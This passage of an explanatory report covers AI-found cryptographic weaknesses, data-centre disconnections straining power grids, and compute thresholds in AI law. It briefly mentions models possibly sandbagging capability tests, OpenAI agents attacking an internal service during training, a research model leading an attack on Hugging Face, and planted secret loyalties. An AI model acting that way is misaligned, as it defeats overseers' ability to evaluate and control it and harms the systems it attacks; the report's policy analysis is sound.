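Someone who wants to read other people's messages doesn't need an army. Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number called a key, and the crudest attack, known as brute force, is to try every key. A common length is 128 bits, which allows 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, different keys. Suppose an attacker can try 10^21 keys a second, which is about the rate at which the whole Bitcoin network makes guesses:

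3.4 × 10^38 keys ÷ 10^21 keys per second = 3.4 × 10^17 seconds ≈ 11 billion years

On average, the search would find the right key halfway through, after more than five billion years. Finishing the search in one year would take about 11 billion machines the size of the Bitcoin network. At 15 gigawatts each, they would use roughly 900 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Colossus 2 wouldn't do better. Its peak is about 1.5 × 10^21 operations a second, but testing one key takes many operations, and AI chips aren't designed for that kind of work.

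Brute force works on shorter keys. DES, the US government's encryption standard from 1977, used 56-bit keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. At 10^21 trials a second, trying every DES key would take less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

Defenders can counter brute-force attacks with little extra computation by using longer keys. AES, the standard that replaced DES, scrambles data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and in 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. The longer key therefore takes the user about 40% more work, but it multiplies a brute-force attacker's work by 3.4 × 10^38, which no plausible growth in computing power could match.

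### A known weakness plus a large computation

SHA-1 is a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any size into a 160-bit fingerprint. Programs used these fingerprints to check that nobody had altered a file. This check works only if nobody can find a collision, which is a pair of different files with the same fingerprint.

Finding a collision, meaning two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint, takes about 2^80 attempts by trial and error. Matching one particular file would take about 2^160. A collision takes far fewer because any two files will do, just as two people in a small crowd are likely to share a birthday. In 2005, the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues described a mathematical weakness that would greatly shorten the search. Nobody had enough computing power to use it on the full SHA-1 function until 2017, when Marc Stevens and colleagues at a Dutch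 research institute and Google produced two different PDF files with the same fingerprint.

Their attack took about 2^63 SHA-1 calculations, equivalent to 6,500 years on one ordinary processor followed by 110 years on one graphics chip. It was still about 100,000 times less work than brute force. The table shows how long each search would take at 10^21 trials a second:

| Search | Number of trials | Time |
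|---|---|---|
| Every 56-bit DES key | 7 × 10^16 | 0.00007 seconds |
| SHA-1 collision, 2017 method | 9 × 10^18 | 0.009 seconds |
| SHA-1 collision, brute force | 1.2 × 10^24 | 20 minutes |
| Every 128-bit key | 3.4 × 10^38 | 11 billion years |
| Every 256-bit key | 1.2 × 10^77 | 4 × 10^48 years |

As the third row shows, a network as large as Bitcoin's, but built to compute SHA-1, could now find a collision by brute force. Nobody had such a network in 2017, but the known weakness in SHA-1 made the attack feasible with one company's spare machines.

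Flame, a spying program that researchers discovered on computers in the Middle East in 2012, used a collision in an older hash function, MD5, to pass itself off as a Microsoft update. By then MD5 was so weak that the attack didn't need an exceptional computer.

### AI that finds better methods

In 2026, AI models began to find such weaknesses themselves. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakens HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was a candidate for a US government standard. The other is a faster attack on a version of AES reduced from the usual 10 rounds to 7.

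Neither attack affected a production system or threatened anyone's data at the time. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the AES attack still requires the target to encrypt an impractical number of messages chosen by the attacker. The model did most of the research, while people set the direction, supplied the computers and checked the results at length.

The AES result gives a rare indication of how much computation such a discovery takes. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones. Finding it took about a week and cost about $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for its models. If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour to rent, that sum would rent one for 40,000 hours, enough for about 10^22 FLOP at 10% utilisation. Training Grok 4 took tens of thousands of times as much computation. Chips would have to improve at the recent rate for 13 to 17 years before the same money bought an equal gain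 in brute-force computation.

The $100,000 doesn't include the cost of training the model, which must have been far higher. One success also doesn't show how often similar attempts fail.

A better method of attack can also be useless in practice. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks some of the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two post-quantum standards for encryption and signatures that are designed to resist quantum computers. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* explains that the algorithm beats existing attacks only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses, and is much slower at the sizes in use.

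A new attack can be faster in theory but unusable in practice if the number of steps it needs grows slowly from a very high starting point. Suppose an old attack takes 2^n steps for an n-bit key and a new one takes 2^(n/2 + 500). The new attack is faster only when n is above 1,000, and at that size neither could ever finish. Outside reviewers called the scale of Anthropic's attack "galactic", though they expected people to improve it. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in the family of mathematical problems that both standards use.

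### The announcements of December 2026

Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that leading AI companies had told it about discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement on 5 December. In the version published by OpenAI, the companies say their researchers, while testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They describe these weaknesses as flaws in the underlying mathematics that had always been there, and say they are unrelated to the lattice papers, Anthropic's November work on post-quantum standards.

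Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes the NSA as saying that the discoveries, together with the existing danger from quantum computers, pose a "significant threat". MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that a joint statement by the NSA and two other US government bodies found no "immediate and widespread" threat from recent advances in AI. These statements are less contradictory than they sound, because the first also covers quantum computers and a threat can be serious without being immediate. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they are able to, so a message sent today could be exposed by a method that becomes practical in ten years.

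The companies haven't said which cryptographic systems are affected, how the attacks work or exactly when they found them. They also haven't said how much compute the models used, how many attempts failed, or how much compute an attacker would need to exploit the weaknesses. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether the discoveries resemble SHA-1 in 2005, when the weakness was known but took too much compute to exploit, or MD5 in 2012.

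The weaknesses are probably in public-key methods such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which let strangers agree on a key or check a signature, and not in AES. This is inferred from the recommended remedy. Governments and companies want everyone to move sooner to post-quantum standards, which the companies say use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Those standards mainly replace public-key methods.

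Outsiders cannot verify much of this, and AI companies benefit from a reputation for powerful models. The claims are more believable because OpenAI and Anthropic have brought forward the replacement of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, also said he had been briefed and called it "a big deal". The US standards agency NIST reviewed Anthropic's published work and remained confident in its own post-quantum standards, but it also urged organisations to move faster (NIST, 2026).

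### Trying every answer and finding a better method

The effect of extra compute on brute force is exactly predictable. Doubling the compute lets an attacker search keys one bit longer in the same time, and a defender can add 128 bits with little extra computation. The compute needed to find a better method can't be predicted this way, because it depends on how good the researchers or models are and on whether a weakness exists, which nobody knows in advance. Extra compute can help by training a more capable model or running more attempts, but no amount will be enough if the mathematics is sound.

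Longer keys may not help against a better method of attack. Shor's algorithm, which would let a large quantum computer break RSA, takes only about eight times as many steps when the key is twice as long. Defenders would have to switch to encryption based on different mathematics, which can take years because the old method is built into so many devices.

A method of attack is also much easier to share than a computing cluster. If a large company spends a fortune finding one but the attack needs little computing power, anyone who obtains a description can use it on an ordinary computer. OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore withholding their methods and restricting access to the findings, which they reported to the US government. This secrecy protects the public for a while, but it also leaves a few people with exclusive knowledge of how to attack systems that everyone else relies on. Since the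 two companies found weaknesses separately within months, others with similar models may find them too, and might not tell anyone.

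## Strain on power grids

Large data centres draw so much electricity that they can disturb the power grid just by stopping. This can happen without a sophisticated program, a stolen secret or a hostile owner.

Grids store very little electricity, so power stations have to match what customers use from second to second. North American grids run on alternating current at 60 cycles a second (60 hertz, or Hz). If a lot of demand suddenly disappears, the generators have less to push against, so they spin faster and the frequency rises. Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. Engineers have long planned for the sudden loss of a power station, but according to NERC's *Incident Review*, they haven't planned for equally sudden losses of demand. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the reliability standards for the continent's main grids.

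### Why data centres disconnect together

When a power line has a short circuit, or fault, the voltage drops across the surrounding area until circuit breakers cut off the line, usually within a tenth of a second. The dip makes lights flicker and can crash computers, so data centres have backup systems that take over at once. Some run on batteries and return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Others rely on a heavy flywheel while a diesel engine starts, and usually stay on the engine until somebody switches them back by hand. Some sites also count the dips, and typically three within a minute will move the whole site to backup power until somebody switches it back.

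Setting a data centre to disconnect from the grid after repeated voltage dips makes sense for its owner, since the dips may be the start of a long power cut. But neighbouring data centres experience the same dips, and if their settings are similar, they all disconnect at the same moment.

### The events in Virginia

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. Many faults clear by themselves, so the line's controls automatically tried to reconnect it. This fault was permanent, and the attempts from both ends produced six faults in 82 seconds. The longest lasted 66 milliseconds. During each one, the local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

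About 1,500 MW of data-centre demand switched to backup power. Roughly 1,260 MW of it switched at the third voltage dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off the grid for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to the combination of repeated reconnection and the rule that counts dips. Grid frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage peaked at 7% above normal, and operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting it. NERC considered neither rise dangerous.

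A similar event followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings from PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., and from the Virginia utility Dominion. A poorly tightened connection had overheated, and a wire pulled free. The breakers worked correctly, but data centres drawing 2,970 MW disconnected from the grid. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW of load to disconnect.

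PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two waves. That was more than a fifth of the electricity in use in Dominion's area. The frequency rose to 60.092 Hz. PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, where the rules allow 30, and the data centres returned within half an hour. According to PJM, Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, said the data centres shouldn't have disconnected after such a routine fault.

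The loss in 2026 was about four times the power capacity of the largest single AI site, so it took many sites to cause it. The kind of computing did not matter much. NERC (2026) has also reviewed cases in which cryptocurrency miners stopped drawing power after ordinary faults.

### What a larger loss would do

Generators automatically reduce their output as the frequency rises, roughly in proportion to the rise. A first estimate can therefore assume that twice the loss causes twice the rise. The 2024 event gives

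0.047 Hz ÷ 1.5 GW ≈ 0.031 Hz per gigawatt (GW)

| Sudden loss of demand | Peak frequency, scaled from 2024 | Measured peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 GW | 60.047 Hz | 60.047 Hz |
| 3 GW | 60.094 Hz | none |
| 3.8 GW | 60.119 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| 10 GW | 60.31 Hz | none |

The rise in 2026 was about a quarter smaller than the estimate. The frequency may not have been exactly 60 Hz when each event began, and different power stations were running. Dominion's timeline also puts the second wave about a minute after the first, when generators would already have started to respond. However, PJM's readings show nearly the whole drop happening sooner. Scaling from the 2026 event instead gives 60.24 Hz for a loss of 10 GW.

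At either figure for 10 GW, the frequency would stay below 60.5 Hz, and NERC's standards generally require generators in the eastern grid to stay connected below that level. But the estimate assumes that the grid responds to a large loss as it does to a small one, which may not be true. On a mild night with little demand, generators already running at their minimum output couldn't reduce it, so the frequency would rise more. The surplus power would also flow into neighbouring grids. In July 2026, PJM's exports to its neighbours jumped from about 2,100 MW to 5,300 MW in 30 seconds, and a surge three times as large might overload the lines that carry it.

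Voltage is probably the greater danger. The second wave in 2026 disconnected because the first had raised the voltage, and power stations also disconnect if the voltage gets too high. Once enough of them disconnect, the grid goes from too much power to too little. In April 2025, rising voltage made power stations in Spain disconnect one after another, and most of Spain and Portugal lost power for much of a day. Data centres didn't cause that blackout, but it shows that high voltage can bring down a grid while the frequency still looks normal.

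Virginia's two main clusters of data centres couldn't cause a 10 GW loss of demand, because their separate peaks add up to about 6.4 GW. PJM serves around 10 GW of large computing sites across its whole region (PJM, 2026), so nearly all of them would currently have to disconnect at once. It forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030, which would make such a loss much more plausible. The same loss would raise the frequency considerably more on a smaller grid, such as the one in Texas, which is largely separate from its neighbours.

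### Swings during training

Data centres can disturb a grid even while they stay connected. In a training run, thousands of chips each calculate part of an adjustment to the model's weights, then exchange results before starting the next. They use more power while calculating than while waiting for one another, and because they do each at the same time, the whole site's demand rises and falls. Meta reported in 2024 that such pauses during the training of its Llama 3 models could instantly change a site's power use by tens of megawatts. If a site drew 1,000 MW while calculating and 600 MW while waiting, its demand would swing by 400 MW in every cycle.

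The timing of swings in demand matters as much as their size. Generators in distant parts of a grid naturally speed up and slow down against one another, typically in cycles of one to ten seconds. Demand that varies at the same rate can make this motion grow. NERC's *LLTF Kickoff Presentations* include a scenario in which several large sites vary their demand this way at the same time, nobody can find the source in time, and parts of the grid disconnect. NERC has observed significant oscillations from large loads, but none is known to have broken up a grid.

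How much a site's power draw swings depends on the type of computation. In a training run spread over a whole site, the chips work in step, and the swing gets bigger as more chips take part. Bitcoin miners' chips work independently, and so do most of the chips in a service that answers millions of people's questions.

### Technical remedies

The main remedy for sudden disconnections is a ride-through requirement, a rule that a site must stay connected through voltage dips of a given depth and length. The faults of 2024 each lasted less than a tenth of a second, so batteries could easily have covered them. Many sites might therefore be able to comply mostly by changing settings, though older equipment may not cope. Wind and solar farms used to have the same problem, and PJM agreed on voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019. ESIG, an association of grid engineers, warns that applying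 requirements to finished sites is costly and difficult, as the industry learned from wind and solar power.

Utilities can also change how they reconnect a faulty line. The voltage dips of 2024 came in pairs, and if the pairs had been more than a minute apart, no data centre would have counted three dips within a minute. The drawback is that the line might stay out of service longer after a brief fault.

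Developers can smooth the swings in power use during training in several ways. They can give the chips meaningless calculations to do while they wait, which is simple but wastes electricity. They can limit how quickly the chips change their power use, which may slow training. They can also install batteries that charge during pauses and discharge during calculations.

Ramp limits cap how fast a site's demand may change, in megawatts per minute. They matter most when sites come back after a fault, because several gigawatts returning at once would pull the grid's frequency down. Under a limit of 50 MW per minute, a 1,000 MW site would take 20 minutes to return to full demand. The limit is harder to meet when demand is falling, because a training run that crashes cuts demand immediately unless batteries or filler calculations take up the difference.

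### What the authorities have done

NERC first asked utilities and grid operators in September 2025 how they were dealing with large computing sites. Their models couldn't predict how sites accounting for 77% of the data-centre demand NERC examined (25,504 of 33,282 MW) would respond to a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*. Planners therefore can't work out beforehand how much of this demand, if any, a particular fault would disconnect, so they don't know how close they are to a serious loss.

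On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level and only the third in its history, as Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026) notes. The alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), lists seven actions for utilities and grid operators. They should collect data on each computing site's backup systems and on whether it does AI training, inference or mining, and study what would happen if many sites disconnected at once. They should also test new sites, record how sites behave during faults, set up direct communication with site operators, and review a site again when it grows or changes its use, for example from mining to AI training. Finally, they should make sure that ordinary faults don't cause a loss of demand. Utilities and grid operators had to report back by 3 August, but NERC can't punish them for ignoring the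 advice.

On 16 July, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards by the end of the year and a plan for further standards by March 2027, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026). NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026).

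NERC's first standards mainly concern the conditions for connecting a site and the data that planners need to model it. Wharton said in August that the standards wouldn't set a minimum for ride-through. NERC expects to add one in 2027. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reports that the standards would apply to sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above. In May, NERC was considering a threshold of 20 MW. A hundred sites of 40 MW each could together drop as much demand as PJM lost in July, but the higher threshold would exclude all of them.

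PJM wants to move faster, and its proposal would require sites of 50 MW or more to ride through disturbances in voltage and frequency from 16 January 2027. Existing sites would have at least a year to comply. PJM says the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if the data centres had followed them. That seems likely, since the fault was brief and the breakers worked, but the sites that caused the event could go on disconnecting until early 2028. Limits on ramps are still to come.

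The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, responded to the May alert by arguing that data centres can help the grid because their demand encourages companies to build power stations. Its vice president Aaron Tinjum also told SAN that the guidance should reflect what the equipment can and can't do, and shouldn't single out one industry. His point about singling out one industry is fair, since NERC has seen similar losses at oil and gas sites, and a rule could apply to any large customer whose equipment disconnects this easily. But new power stations don't stop data centres from disconnecting after a dip, and in PJM's region they aren't keeping up with demand. The Tom's Hardware article *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* reports that PJM has asked FERC to let it cut off new data centres before households in a shortage, unless the data centres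 bring their own supply.

### Whether a blackout would be a catastrophe

Two past events, neither related to data centres, give an idea of the harm a regional blackout can do. The blackout of August 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Most had power again within two days, but a later study estimated that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City. Millions of homes lost power during the Texas winter storm of February 2021, some of them for days. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, many of them from cold.

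A large blackout would be a disaster, but not a catastrophe in the sense used for the other hazards, some of which could kill most of humanity or put one group permanently in power. Blackouts end, and help can come from outside the affected area. A blackout also can't spread around the world, because North America's eastern, western and Texas grids exchange little power with one another and none with other continents.

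An outage of several months would be far worse, since water, food and medicine all depend on electricity. A sudden loss of demand would probably have to destroy many large transformers to cause one, and these can take more than a year to replace. Protective equipment is designed to prevent such damage, and it worked every time in Virginia. An attacker might do more damage than an accident by switching many sites off and on at the worst moments. According to the consultancy TRC, one gap NERC has identified in its standards is that none of them prevents hostile control of the systems that operate large loads.

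## Compute thresholds in law

The proposed American grid standards apply to computing sites above a certain number of megawatts, while laws about AI models usually apply to models trained with more than a certain total number of FLOP. A compute threshold normally determines which developers have to test their models, publish safety plans or report accidents, rather than forbidding anything.

### Why lawmakers count operations

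Laws on dangerous AI need a substitute for danger itself, because nobody can measure danger directly or test a model that doesn't exist yet. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the best one available. A developer can calculate it before training begins. The earlier example of a model with 500 billion weights came to about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would pass Europe's threshold of 10^25 but not the American ones of 10^26.

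Training costs also rise with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26, so a threshold leaves out universities and most small companies. Cloud companies can check roughly how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its data. Thresholds are also hard to evade, because using less compute usually produces a less capable model. If the law used a test score instead, a developer could train the model to do badly on that test.

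Compute is less closely connected with danger. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, models with lower error tend to have more abilities, and models with more abilities tend to pose more risk, but none of these relationships is exact. Suppose each has a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connects compute with risk. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8³, or about 0.51, so compute accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. The 0.8 is invented, but Heim and Koessler also call compute a very crude proxy.

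### What the laws require

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, and so to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would pass the threshold in about three days and Colossus 2 in about five hours, both far less than the two weeks allowed for notification. But providers must also give notice of models that will cross the threshold, so the Commission should normally hear about them before training ends.

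The European Commission uses a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model is "general-purpose" at all. The figure applies to models that can generate language, or images or video from text. These models have lighter duties, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy.

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It is less clear what counts as compliance. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) notes that the Commission hasn't yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models. Providers can follow a code of practice, but only official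 standards would create a legal presumption that they comply.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. Developers above it must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Violations can cost up to $1 million each.

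New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue figures but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois' SB 315 also targets developers of frontier models.

The American figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Developers planning or carrying out training above that level had to notify the government, describe how they protected the model's weights and share the results of safety tests. The order had a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Grok 3, the first model whose training Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP, came out the following month.

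All these rules depend on developers reporting their own compute. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check the figures. An outsider's estimate can be wrong by a factor of three, so it might not show that a developer who reported 9 × 10^25 FLOP used well over 10^26.

### What better algorithms do to a fixed number

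If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 ÷ g^t after t years:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Cost of chips after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 6.7 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 | $6 million |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $800,000 |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $100,000 |

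The costs start from Heim and Koessler's $70 million and assume that chip performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49-fold a year. With a threefold gain, the compute needed for the capability drops below the European threshold in just over two years. With a sixfold gain, this takes about 15 months, and after three years a small company could afford to reproduce the capability.

The first row uses the Gundlach study's estimate for small-scale training. If improvements mostly help very large runs, small developers catch up more slowly than the usual estimates imply. After three years of improvement at 1.5-fold a year, the compute needed to reach the same capability would still be above the European threshold, though well below the American one.

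As training runs grow, more models pass any fixed compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP and 81 will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with more models added each year than the year before. A fixed threshold can come to cover many ordinary models while missing newer ones that have the same capabilities but were trained with less compute.

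A compute threshold may need to rise or fall over time, depending on its purpose. It should rise with the largest training runs if the purpose is to watch for abilities nobody has seen before, but fall as efficiency improves if the purpose is to cover every model that could, say, help someone make a biological weapon. Heim and Koessler note that lowering the threshold brings in many small developers who can't easily bear the costs. They also treat the rate of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast the threshold might need to fall, because society may learn to cope with a given ability, for instance by fixing the security flaws that older models can find.

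The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests that the threshold should rise as models improve. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and in February 2026 a review was among its priorities for the year, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). In April it still hadn't committed to a change, though tens of models were about to pass the threshold, as Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. At the end of July, the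 threshold in force was still 10^25 floating-point operations.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

Heim and Koessler recommended leaving fine-tuning out of the compute count. When they wrote, it usually took about 1% as much compute as the first stage of training, and at most about 14% for a large model. Their advice is now outdated. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its charts showed about as much compute going into reinforcement learning as into the first stage. SB 53 counts both, and a recital in the AI Act counts everything done to improve a model before release. Counting the later stages doesn't fully solve the problem, because the scaling laws behind the thresholds describe only the first stage. An extra 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning may add much more or much less capability than the same amount of first-stage training.

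Compute spent after training is harder to deal with. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that a developer could make a model below the threshold as capable as one above it by letting it use far more computation on each task. Ord doubts that a model of GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times as much computation per task. But he also shows results from ARC Prize, which runs tests of reasoning, in which performance was still improving after a 10,000-fold increase.

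Adding inference to the training total wouldn't help much. For a model with 10^11 active weights, even a billion tokens of reasoning about a single problem take only 2 × 10^20 FLOP, a fifty-thousandth of the European threshold. Yet that much reasoning could let the model find a security flaw it would otherwise miss. The total for all users would be much larger, but it would mostly measure how popular the model was.

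A threshold that properly accounted for inference would depend on how people use a model as well as on how the developer made it. As a possible fix, Ord suggests covering every system above 10^26 FLOP of first-stage training and some systems above a lower figure, presumably those that use a lot of inference. Regulators would then have to know how a customer was running the model, possibly on the customer's own machines.

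### Small, specialised and distilled models

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that a model's size has become a poor guide to its ability. The best score on a public leaderboard among models with 13 billion weights or fewer rose from 39% to 77% in about two years. The 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 easily outperformed Falcon, a model from Abu Dhabi with 180 billion weights.

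This comparison is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it appears, because Hooker counts weights, whereas the legal thresholds are set in operations. Meta trained the smaller model, Llama, on about 15 trillion word fragments, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, training took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon. Falcon was over 22 times larger but used only about five times as much compute. Even so, the better model used less compute, and a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have covered only the worse one.

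Specialised models are a more serious problem. According to Heim and Koessler, biological tools such as protein structure predictors generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. To account for this, Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological data. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded that by a factor of six, but Hooker says that it and similar models didn't seem clearly more dangerous than earlier ones. Developers could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

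Distillation means training a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". Suppose a teacher with 10^11 active weights writes a trillion tokens, and a student with 10 billion weights trains on them:

Teacher's writing: 2 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^23 FLOP

Student's training: 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP

Under the AI Act's recital, computation used to generate artificial training data counts, so the student's total is 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The European threshold is nearly 40 times higher, although the teacher may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a smaller version of a larger model still counts as general-purpose if the larger one did, but that status alone brings only the lighter duties. The bill that New York's legislature passed in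 June 2025 addressed distillation more directly by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

The Commission's guidelines leave another gap for modified models. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Grok 4, a third of the estimated training compute is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, so a company could use more compute than the American threshold to modify it without becoming the modified model's provider in Europe.

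### First filters, moving thresholds and other triggers

Heim and Koessler mainly reply that compute should only pick out the models worth examining, and that test results should then determine what precautions each one needs. The AI Act partly works this way, since the provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can try to show that it doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. In principle this covers distilled and other efficient models, but someone has to identify them first.

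How much a threshold's errors matter depends on the duty it triggers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends thresholds for requirements such as registration, where covering a harmless model creates only some unnecessary paperwork. This is a good answer to complaints that thresholds cover too much, but it doesn't address dangerous models that fall below them. It also wouldn't justify banning a model based on compute alone, which would require much better evidence that models above the threshold are dangerous.

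Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts each year to cover a set percentage of new models, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold set at a tenth of the compute of the largest known model, which would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP if that model is Grok 4. Automatic adjustment avoids years of argument in Brussels, but the developers of the largest models mostly keep their compute secret, so the regulator might calculate the threshold from outdated figures. If the threshold only rises, legal duties would also stop applying to some models that are still as dangerous as before.

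Revenue is easier to check than compute, and SB 53 uses a revenue threshold to reserve its heaviest duties for companies that can afford them. But revenue is a weak indicator of danger. A new company with billions from investors could train one of the world's most capable models before it had any revenue.

Tested capability is closer to what lawmakers care about than compute is, and OpenAI already uses it in its internal safety rules. As a legal trigger, it has three drawbacks. A failed test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, since a better prompt might bring it out. Developers, and possibly models, could deliberately lower the scores. Testing also can't begin until there is a model to test, and OpenAI's agents attacked an internal service during training. A compute threshold can require precautions from the first day of a training run, so the two work better together.

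### Which hazards a threshold would catch

Training thresholds are best suited to accidents with very large models. Any threshold low enough to cover GPT-5.6 Sol would probably also have covered the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, but it couldn't have shown which was more dangerous. The timing of the duties also matters, because the AI Act mainly concerns models that companies put on the European market, and OpenAI never planned to release the research models. California's requirement to report on internal use is more relevant, but a summary sent to the state wouldn't have fixed the impossible tasks or the shared service.

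A threshold could also cover a large model containing a learned optimiser with a harmful goal, since it applies regardless of the model's inner workings. It would miss smaller models of this kind, and a learned planner can be very small, as in the Sokoban network. It would also miss a simple credit-scoring program whose forecasts make borrowers default.

These laws cover training, so they don't apply to simulated people, however much computation the simulation takes, unless those people arise inside a model that someone is training. At 10^15 FLOP/s, 10^26 FLOP would run one simulated brain for about 3,000 years. Running copies of a finished model isn't training either, so a company that trained one model above the threshold would have the same legal status whether it ran ten copies or ten million.

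The laws cover part of the danger from deliberate misuse. They may require a developer to assess whether its model could help with a cyberattack, but they don't limit the computation used to plan one. Claude's improved attack on a weakened version of AES took about 10^22 FLOP of inference, a ten-thousandth of the American threshold. Planting a secret loyalty in a finished model would also take very little training compute. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would exempt an army of AI soldiers loyal to one head of state.

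For power grids, the relevant quantity is megawatts, so a training threshold wouldn't cover a Bitcoin mine however much electricity it used.

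## How large compute projects can be monitored

Laws with compute thresholds rely on developers to report their own figures. An outsider can try to check those figures by starting with the chips, which few factories can make, and working towards the job running on them. Each step reveals more about the project but usually needs more help from its owner.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews ways for one government to check on another's AI projects. It assumes that a cheater has the resources of a state, so some methods it rates as weak might work well enough on a company. Ansari rates 20 hardware-based methods and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. The last column of the table mostly follows these two assessments.

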